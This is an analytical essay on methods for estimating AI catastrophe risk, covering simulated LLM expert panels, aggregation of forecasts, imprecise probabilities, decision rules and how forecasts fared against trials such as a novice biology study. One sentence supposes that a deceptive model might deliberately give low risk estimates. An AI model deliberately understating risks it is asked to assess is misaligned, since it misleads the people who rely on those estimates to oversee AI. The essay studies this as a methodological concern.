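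The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they usually work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself accepts that its human baseline is ageing and planned a new round for autumn 2026. In a different comparison, run by the forecasting site Metaculus and described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters still outperformed individual bots.

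Good Judgment also asks whether the best systems make their own forecasts or copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked every forecaster on ForecastBench with enough resolved market questions and found that none beat the market price it was shown, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't beat the market price either.

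AI has matched strong human forecasters on this benchmark, which is good evidence that it can handle questions about elections, prices and sport. But it has no market price to copy when estimating the success rate of a new kind of cyberattack, and there is no series of past catastrophes to test a forecast of 0.47% against.

### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

Averaging several estimates helps because one expert's error can cancel another's. It helps much less when the errors are alike. If each of n estimates is equally unreliable and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

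n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, five are worth 1.1, and so are a thousand.

Lorenz and Fritz found a clear example of a shared error. The ransomware worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. The question was about the size of the payment, since the chance of payment was already a separate step in the risk model. Four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which would have counted the chance of payment twice. The human experts started from $550,000.

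The second round made the problem worse. The only Claude Opus 4.1 persona that had started from the correct figure first estimated $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed it was far above the others. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and explained the likely confusion. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten initial estimates for the easiest task were within 6% of $550,000.

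The mistake lowers the payment by 70%, the same size as the largest gap SaferAI reported between its simulated and human experts. The simulated experts may have misread the question in the same way, in which case part of that gap would not come from different views about AI.

Human experts also share errors, because they read the same threat reports and attend the same conferences, so they differ from models in this respect only by degree. Using models from several developers should help more than adding personas, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. AIRO follows this advice only in part, because its four launch models come from four families but only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

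### Circular estimates and self-assessment

Some of the circularity is built into the procedure. SaferAI used a language model to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, then asked simulated experts to estimate risk from that ranking. If the model misjudges what makes a task hard, it can make the same mistake again when it simulates the experts. SaferAI had a human expert check part of the ranking, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

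Published forecasts can also influence AIRO's models, which search the web and can find LEAP's figures and perhaps AIRO's own from the week before. Any agreement with LEAP could then come from reading LEAP's figures. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as LEAP's, so they are not simple copies, but a model can still start from a published number and adjust it. The institute could test for this by running the same questions with and without access to earlier forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz avoided the problem in their two cyber comparisons by choosing human studies published after the models' training data ended.

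Models may also misjudge how dangerous systems like themselves are. A model's training data mostly describes older AI, so it may underrate the newest systems. Developers also train models in how to discuss AI risk, which could push the estimates either way, and a deceptive model might deliberately give low ones. So far, SaferAI's simulated experts have given lower estimates than humans, but the AIRO ensemble gave higher ones, as did Opus 4.1 on the ransomware study. This is evidence against a tendency in all models to play down the danger, though any one of them could still be biased.

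Lorenz and Fritz reply that analysts can examine a simulated expert's reasoning more closely than a person's. The ransom mistake partly supports them. The $165,000 figure appeared in the longer reasoning trace that Opus 4.1 produced before answering. Its written explanations described only modest increases and never included the figure, so an auditor who read only the published explanations would have missed it.

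### Who stands behind the number?

Unlike a human expert, a simulated expert cannot declare a conflict of interest, answer a critic or lose its reputation over careless work. The company whose AI is being assessed may also have built the model that simulates the expert. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were wary of the method because it is new and has little empirical support, but they still wanted researchers to test it.

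One advantage of simulated panels is that anyone with the prompts and a few dollars can rerun them with a different assumption, whereas a critic who distrusts a human panel can't reconvene it. But a panel that is easy to rerun also makes it easy to keep trying until the answer is convenient. For example, an analyst could report GPT-5.1's estimates to show few ransomware attacks, or Opus 4.1's to show many. As with the pooling rule, analysts should choose the models, the wording and the number of runs in advance, and publish every run.

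Most of the people running these panels don't propose to do without humans. The institute calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement to human elicitation", and SaferAI keeps a human reviewer. But reviewing finished estimates is a weaker check than making independent ones, because reviewers tend to anchor on the numbers they are shown.

### What agreement with humans can show

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. If a simulated panel's estimate is 33%, the human panel's is 35% and the true probability is 5%, the close match shows only that the simulated panel can reproduce the human panel's estimate, not that either is accurate. An analyst who already trusts human panels can use a simulated one for scenarios that no human panel has time to estimate, provided the two would also agree on those scenarios. So far SaferAI has compared complete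 risk estimates for one of nine scenarios, and the totals didn't match.

Disagreement is more informative, because if two estimates of a risk differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of three or more. The analyst can use these disagreements to decide where to spend the human experts' limited time. In the ransomware scenario, the experts would spend it on the number of attackers and attempts, and hardly any on the probabilities.

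Organisers can also use simulated experts to test their questions before the human experts see them, even if the simulated estimates are inaccurate. The payment question confused eight of ten simulated experts, and finding that out cost less than an hour of a specialist's time.

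## Should the result be reported as a point, a distribution or an interval?

Whether people or language models supply the estimates, the analyst has to decide how to present them. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause $10 billion in damage next year, and they answer 0.2%, 0.8%, 1.5%, 2.5% and 25%. An analyst could report this in five ways:

| Form | What the analyst reports | What a decision-maker learns | What is missing |
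|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 6% (the mean) | The expected loss, $600 million | Four of the five experts gave 2.5% or less |
| Distribution | A one in five chance for each answer | How far the experts disagree, and how much of the total comes from one of them | Any reason for weighting them equally |
| Interval | 0.2% to 25% | The limits of expert opinion | Most of the answers are near the bottom |
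| Band | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | The rough size of the risk, for comparison with others | Two experts are below the band and one is above it |
| Set of probabilities | The five answers, with no weights | Which figures at least one expert would defend | A single expected loss |

A report with room for only one of these should usually give the distribution, because readers can calculate the mean, the interval and the band from it but can't recover the distribution from any of them.

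A decision-maker who cares only about next year's expected loss needs only the 6% figure. Over a longer period, that figure alone can mislead her. If the chance were 6% every year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 46%. If instead one of the five experts has given the correct chance for every year, and nobody knows which expert, the ten-year chance is only 28%, because four of the five estimates make an attack unlikely even over ten years.

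*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model that uses one distribution for uncertainty about what will happen and a separate, second-order distribution for the variation among experts. Readers who find distributions difficult may prefer a few levels of harm with a probability for each, which is how MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* displays expert answers on 24 AI risks.

### Why the mean can lie outside the middle half

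The middle half of the five answers runs from 0.8% to 2.5%, but the mean is 6% because the fifth expert said 25%. The mean depends on how high that answer is, while the middle half depends only on how the answers rank. If the fifth expert had said 50%, the mean would have been 11% and the middle half would not have changed.

The same thing happens with smooth curves. For a lognormal distribution with median m and spread σ,

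mean = m × e^(σ²/2),

75th percentile = m × e^(0.674σ).

The mean overtakes the 75th percentile when σ exceeds 1.35. At that point the 90% range runs from about a ninth of the median to nine times the median, which is not unusual for AI risk. With a median of $10 million, the results are:

| 90% range | Middle half | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $3.3 million to $30 million | $6.4 million to $15.7 million | $12.5 million |
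| $1 million to $100 million | $3.9 million to $25.7 million | $26.6 million |
| $100,000 to $1 billion | $1.5 million to $66 million | $504 million |

The chart of results from SaferAI's ransomware panel shows the mean as a bar and the middle half as a line. The top of the bar is correctly drawn above the whole line, because the mean is higher than the 75th percentile.

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that modelling AI risk with distributions should move people towards the lower end of their existing beliefs. This reasonably describes where most of a lopsided distribution lies, but it is not a reason to expect smaller losses on average, because the expected loss depends on the mean.

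### An average year that never happens

SaferAI's mixture of expert opinions describes uncertainty about average annual damage, not about the damage in any one year, and the two can differ greatly for rare attacks. On the invented panel, the experts' figures imply average annual losses of $20 million, $80 million, $150 million, $250 million and $2.5 billion. A chart of those averages would stop at $2.5 billion, even though the same panel gives a 6% chance that next year's loss will be $10 billion.

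Murray and colleagues summarise their method as supporting claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but it supports such claims only about expected annual damage, which is how they word it in their introduction. A finance minister who read the chart as a forecast of next year's damage would set aside far too little for a bad year.

Murray and colleagues mention a remedy they did not use, a two-level simulation. It first draws a value for each risk factor, then simulates many separate years using those values. For the invented panel, about 6% of the simulated years would have a $10 billion loss and the rest would have none.

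This would still leave out extreme losses that the experts never considered. SaferAI would model those separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that people find it hard to judge such losses intuitively. It adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the expected loss, as Kaplan and Garrick did.

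The choice of experts also affects the tail. In the ransomware model, the human experts' distribution had a heavier tail for more capable AI, but the simulated experts' distribution didn't. One would expect a heavier tail when people estimate the effects of systems that don't exist yet.

### Bands that span a factor of ten

Many engineers estimate small probabilities only roughly. Analysts who compare hundreds or thousands of risks often round each probability to 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by an engineer with a background in refining and chemicals.

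*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies bands of this kind to AI. An assessor puts each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The lowest is for events that are almost impossible, and each of the others spans a factor of ten. The assessor also picks one of six severity levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table then converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9.

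A $10 billion loss is at the third severity level, so the five invented experts would give risk levels of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them review the reasons for their estimates and adopt the highest reasonable one. The team would settle on 7 if the others found the fifth expert's reasons sound, and on 6 otherwise.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands make estimates easier to produce and avoid the false precision of an exact probability for something that has never happened. They illustrate each band with familiar events, but some of these are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row is listed between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656. In poker, a straight flush and four of a kind are in each other's bands. Since the scale's designers made these mistakes with dice and cards, assessors will probably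 also put epidemics in the wrong bands.

Probability bands are too coarse for measuring uplift. A fivefold increase moves a risk up one band if it goes from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the risk stays in the same band if it goes from 1.5% to 7.5%. Some severity levels are even wider, so $40 billion and $34 trillion in damage both count as level 4.

Multiplying probability bands increases the uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If an assessor knows only the band for each of the three, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. Bands are useful for deciding which of several hundred scenarios to model properly, but they are a poor substitute for modelling them.

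### Lower and upper probabilities

Combining the experts' estimates into a distribution requires weights, and giving each of five experts 20% is only a convention. Analysts who don't think the evidence justifies any particular weights can use imprecise probability methods, which report a range or set of probabilities without weighting them.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, follows the statistician Peter Walley, who explains such ranges in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the $10 billion attack happens. Someone with a precise probability of 6% would buy the ticket for anything under $6 and sell it for anything over $6. Someone with a lower probability of 0.2% and an upper probability of 25% would pay at most 20 cents for it and want at least $25 to sell it. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

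A set of probabilities can hold more information than a pair of limits. Suppose a panel assessing a two-step attack gives phishing a 20 to 50% chance of working, and malware a 10 to 40% chance if the phishing works. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives a range of 2% to 20% for the whole attack. But the panel may consist of one expert who said 50% for phishing and 10% for malware, and another who said 20% and 40%. Their figures for the whole attack are 5% and 8%, so keeping each expert's two estimates together gives a much narrower range. The wider range is appropriate only if each expert could be right about one step and wrong about the other.

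A probability box extends lower and upper probabilities from a single event to a whole curve. For every amount of damage, it gives the lowest and highest probability that damage will stay below that amount. For example, an analyst might give a 30 to 60% chance of damage under $1 million and a 90 to 99% chance of damage under $1 billion. The true curve can have any shape that fits between the limits.

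Dempster–Shafer theory instead lets the analyst represent ignorance by leaving some of the weight unassigned. She might assign 10% to "the attack will happen" and 30% to "it won't", and leave the remaining 60% as "don't know".

Murray and colleagues considered these methods for SaferAI's models. They thought that imprecise probability distinguishes ignorance from chance cleanly but can require demanding calculations, so they chose ordinary Bayesian networks.

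### The CSET brief

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) makes the case for Dempster–Shafer theory to policymakers. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One-third is a reasonable probability for a star on the next roll, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. You know that only two sides are blank, so as many as four of the six could have stars. He calls this 4/6 the Plausibility.

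For a catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: C for certainty that it will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Then

Belief = C,

Plausibility = C + I,

probability = C / (C + N).

All three are the same number when there is no ignorance, but they can be far apart when there is a lot. An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which makes catastrophe fairly implausible. She might also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case she has almost no evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out. Lohn argues that these are different messages to a policymaker, and that a policymaker can't tell from a single probability which one the expert intends.

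Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, whose probabilities he puts at 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005, in which case they would have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe but differed over the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. He grants that the groups' actual arguments suggest their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

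He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions would be useful on the invented panel, where it matters a lot whether the fifth expert's 25% rests on evidence or on a lack of it.

The formulas are harder to recommend. Lohn's formula for probability divides the unknown part in the same proportions as the known part. For the die, that means assuming one of the three hidden sides has a star. For the expert with I = 0.996, 0.4% of the weight determines the whole answer. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would be just as natural, and would change her 25% to about 50%.

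Combining experts adds another choice. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and works out the results under different assumptions about the remaining 85% and 80%:

| What the rest means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
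| The same, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' figures together. They differ in how they treat contradictions, where one expert's certainty of catastrophe is multiplied by the other's certainty that there won't be one. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts them as ignorance. Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling.

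Although the two experts barely disagree, their combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32% depending on how the analyst interprets their answers. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility, and that these measures are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable. His main aim is to make communication clearer rather than to improve accuracy.

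The case is strongest for existential risks. Lohn says that ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, because they are common enough to count and analysts can describe their steps. His brief therefore challenges p(doom) more than it challenges SaferAI's ransomware model.

### When a range says too little

A range can become so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Suppose an attack has six steps, and the analyst knows only that each works between 30% and 90% of the time. The whole attack then works between 0.07% and 53% of the time. If she instead assumes that every value in each range is equally likely and that the errors in her six estimates are unrelated, a simulation gives a 90% interval of about 1% to 12%. This narrower range is more useful, but it depends on those two assumptions, which the wider range does not need.

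New evidence can widen a range. Suppose an analyst knows that AI wrote exactly half the files in a collection of malware. She picks a file at random, so the probability that AI wrote it is 50%. She then runs a new detector on it, but nobody knows how accurate the detector is, and its labels may even be reversed. It flags a share q of the AI-written files and 1 − q of the others, where q could be anything from 10% to 90%. Whether or not the detector flags the file, the probability that AI wrote it could now be anything from 10% to 90%.

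The chance that AI wrote her file is q if the detector flags it and 1 − q if it doesn't, and both lie between 10% and 90%. Either result therefore replaces her precise 50% with a range that tells her very little, which statisticians call dilation. Even if the result really is ambiguous, as a defender of ranges could reply, someone who always prepares for the worst case might pay not to see it, which is odd because the information is free.

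The most practical difficulty with a range is that it doesn't determine a decision by itself. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) explains that with a set of probabilities there may be no single expected value to maximise, so the decision-maker needs another rule. Belief and Plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory have the same problem, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews many of the same rules for that theory.

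### Three rules, three decisions

Suppose a government has the invented panel's five answers and can choose one of three plans. It can do nothing. It can pay $200 million for monitoring that halves the chance of the $10 billion attack. Or it can pay $800 million to replace vulnerable systems, which cuts the chance by 90%. These are the expected costs, including the price of the plan, for three values of the original chance:

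| | 2.5% | 6% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $250 million | $600 million | $2,500 million |
| Monitoring | $325 million | $500 million | $1,450 million |
| Replacement | $825 million | $860 million | $1,050 million |

A government that minimises expected loss uses the mean, 6%, and chooses monitoring, while one that prepares for the worst case uses the highest estimate, 25%, and replaces the systems.

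Under a confidence-based rule, the government ignores probabilities it considers too unlikely to plan for. If it wants to be 80% confident that the true chance is no higher than the one it plans for, it uses 2.5%, because four of the five experts gave that figure or less, and it does nothing. If it wants to be 90% confident, it has to include the fifth expert's estimate and replace the systems. With so few experts, a small change in the required confidence can move the decision from one extreme to the other.

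More cautious rules keep every option that might be best. E-admissibility, for example, keeps any option that has the best expected result for at least one probability in the range. Here it eliminates nothing, because each option is best for some part of the range: doing nothing below 4%, monitoring between 4% and 15%, and replacement above 15%. This result reflects the disagreement, but the government still has to choose among all three options.

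Choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff always gives an answer, though sometimes a strange one. Troffaes describes six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, because every other bet has an expected payoff below 2.35 for some chance of heads in that range. Yet for every chance of heads in the range, at least one of the other bets has an expected payoff above 2.35.

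Minimising expected loss is the most sensible default for a government that faces many risks of this size, since it can't afford to prepare for the worst case of each. Preparing for the worst makes more sense when recovery from the loss would be impossible. Both rules depend heavily on the fifth expert. If she had said 14%, the mean would have been 3.8%, and the government would have done nothing under the expected-loss rule but chosen monitoring under the worst-case rule.

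## What happened when elicited figures were checked against results?

Knowing how often similar experts have been right would help a government decide how seriously to take the fifth expert. A single year's outcome can't show whether a 25% estimate for a rare attack was accurate, but researchers have checked forecasts of nearer events. The most thorough check examined forecasts about a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to measure how much language models help novices with practical biology.

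### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models, then worked independently on five tasks in up to 39 sessions over eight weeks. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials but gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety rules. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

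The main measure, which the organisers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily come from chance.

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry and colleagues give the median forecasts:

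| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The last two columns compare medians, so they show only roughly how much help a typical forecaster expected.

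For the group with language models, the superforecasters' median was three times too high and the virologists' nearly eight times too high. Virologists know the work best, but they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The trial's designers did worse than the median forecaster, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants to recruit.

The superforecasters' lead is weak evidence that they are better at this kind of question. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The two success rates also both depend on how hard the tasks were, so a forecaster who misjudged the tasks would get both wrong. And when the true figures are low, whichever group guesses lowest will look the most skilled.

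### How wrong were they about uplift?

The forecasters overestimated how many people with language models would finish. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 280.

The forecasters' estimate of AI's relative benefit is harder to reject. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasters' medians. A rough interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with language models to 7 points higher, which excludes the 15 points they expected. They could have been right that AI roughly doubles a novice's chance of success, and have mainly overestimated that chance without AI.

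Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the low completion rates, they pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, closer to this estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. An analyst multiplying a baseline by a ratio would have done best with the superforecasters' baseline and the virologists' ratio, but could not have known that beforehand.

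Other results also suggested that the models helped a little. On the core task that most people completed, 69% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Two in five participants with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The forecasters, who had no access to the trial, also overestimated how much the models would help.

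The result is also relevant to Righetti's epidemic model, which starts with an imagined trial in which AI raises success by 10 percentage points. The AI models of mid-2025 don't appear to have raised success that much, although the two trials have different control groups.

### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

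These changes are small given how large the surprise was. One reason may be that the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using language models. Forecasters may also have expected the models of 2028 to be much more helpful than those of 2025.

The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk also moved closer together. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, by contrast, four months of discussion had moved neither side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). But the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's answers at about the same time, so the contrast may not show that a single experiment settles more than months of argument. People with unusual views may simply have moved towards the middle. An organiser could separate the two effects by showing half the panel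 only the results.

The second survey also asked forecasters what they would conclude from a repeat of the trial with newer models. They linked a fivefold increase in skill to roughly twice the risk of an outbreak (0.7% instead of 0.3%), and a tenfold increase, with half of the novices succeeding, to about four times the risk (1.3%). It is plausible that risk would rise less than skill, because someone with the skill still needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection, none of which the trial measured.

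Nobody has tested this link between the trial and real outbreaks, and testing it would be extremely hard. Suppose a future trial did find a fivefold uplift. The chance of a year without an outbreak would then be 99.3% if the forecasters were right that the risk had risen to 0.7%, and 99.7% if it had stayed at 0.3%. An outbreak-free 2028 would therefore be little evidence for either figure over the other. The forecasters thought the trial was a better guide to whether novices could complete the whole laboratory process than to whether anyone would cause an outbreak.

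Their forecasts for future trials will be easier to check. For novices with language models, they expect a median success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may have given too much weight to one result, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. A repeat would need to be larger than the original to distinguish the two forecast rates. With 77 people in the language-model group, 7% is about five successes and 11% is eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

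### AI passed the tests sooner than expected

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI itself, although they overestimated novices using it. The 2025 survey of biological risk closed that February, according to the website Wish Pittsburgh. By April, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably met another of the survey's conditions, on long written answers about biological threats.

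Experts have made similar mistakes outside biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

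The forecasting error most relevant to the cyber models was on Cybench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of the best score was 20 percentage points too low, an exception among the benchmarks it covered. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring more scrutiny.

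Poor forecasts of AI progress largely don't affect SaferAI's method, because it uses a new model's actual Cybench score instead of a forecast. They matter more for unconditional estimates, such as the 0.3% chance of an epidemic in 2028, because those include a guess about how good AI will be by then.

The harder problem for SaferAI's method is estimating the amount of harm from a test score, and the Active Site trial illustrates the risk. Participants who could use o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields, completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. A panel that estimated novices' success from o3's test score could have been badly wrong.

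The opposite mistake is also possible, because the trial measured help from models that are now well over a year old. The models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) all scored between 48.3% and 61% on a related test of troubleshooting experiments with human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. A better score doesn't guarantee better help for a novice, but the help may have changed since the trial.

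### Are accurate forecasters better guides to long-term risk?

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This comparison is a first test of whether people who forecast the next few years well also judge catastrophes well. If they do, panel organisers could identify good judges of catastrophes by waiting a few years.

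The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI progress and worse on green technology. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, for instance, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In green technology, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

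In both cases the superforecasters had expected less change, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. The same tendency may explain why they did best on the Active Site trial. It would also lead them to give low probabilities of catastrophe, whether or not those probabilities are right.

The lack of correlation doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless, because many of the 38 questions were poor tests of skill. They were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Such questions would produce a weak correlation even if skill did carry over. The result still undermines a common argument for preferring one group's long-term estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favoured the superforecasters' lower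 figures partly because of their record against experts on other long-run questions, though it called that evidence "scant". The tournament's results give neither group such an advantage.

The trial forecasts point slightly the other way, since the 15 most accurate people gave a lower outbreak risk than the whole panel, 0.18% against 0.3%. But although these 15 had judged the trial about equally well, the middle half of their outbreak estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

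### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose in autumn 2026, but nobody appears to have published a comparison between the rise and the predictions of SaferAI's cyber models. Murray and colleagues say analysts should review a model that predicts ten times the baseline damage if yearly harm estimates show no effect. A rise in attacks is much weaker evidence for a model than that result would be against it, because almost anyone would have predicted a rise. To be stronger evidence, the size of the rise would have to match the model's prediction better than it matched rival predictions.

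Comparing predicted and reported sizes is difficult because SaferAI's models predict yearly damage, while incident reports often count attacks. If attackers made twice as many attempts but better defences halved their success rate, the damage would stay the same. The models hold defences fixed, so their damage estimates would be wrong even if their estimates of attackers' behaviour were right. Attack counts also depend on the share of victims who report. If that share rose from 20% to 40%, the recorded number would double without any change in crime.

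The analyst must also decide which benchmark score to use, because attackers use many AI models, some far behind the best, and switch when a better or cheaper one appears. Incident records rarely show what part AI played in an attack, and Jackson and colleagues expect attackers who don't use AI to become harder to find as people build it into their work in less obvious ways. Eventually, trials with recruited participants may be the only way to measure uplift.

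Rough data could still settle the largest disagreements. The human panel implied that the most capable AI would multiply ransomware attempts by about six, while the two simulated panels implied about four and 79. If the available counts were uncertain by a factor of three, they could still show that 79 was far too high, though not whether four or six was closer to the truth.

Such a test is fairer when the question and deadline are fixed in advance, because nobody can choose the evidence afterwards. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters about disruption to critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. Someone still has to decide whether an attack was AI-enabled and how much disruption is significant. The question also closed before the autumn, and it concerned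 a single serious event rather than the yearly damage that SaferAI estimates.

### Checking one piece at a time

Flood modellers can compare their predictions with decades of flood records. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues discusses more limited checks.

Backtesting comes closest to an ordinary test. The analyst enters past conditions into the model and compares its output with what happened. A cyber model might take the AI capabilities of 2024 and estimate that year's ransomware losses. But sources differ so widely on the damage that an estimate could match one and be far from another. Experts who already know how 2024 turned out also can't give the estimates they would have given in 2023.

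Sensitivity analysis needs no record of past events. The analyst varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. For the ransomware model, this would confirm that the dispute over the number of gangs matters most, but it would not show which number is right.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether Shapley values stay stable. These divide a total change among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could act. Suppose two factors each double a risk of 1%, taking it to 4%. Whichever acts first adds 1 percentage point and the other adds 2, so each factor averages 1.5 points, which is its Shapley value. If the ranking of the factors stays the same when the analyst uses different experts' estimates, the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong, for example because it leaves out the most common way into a network.

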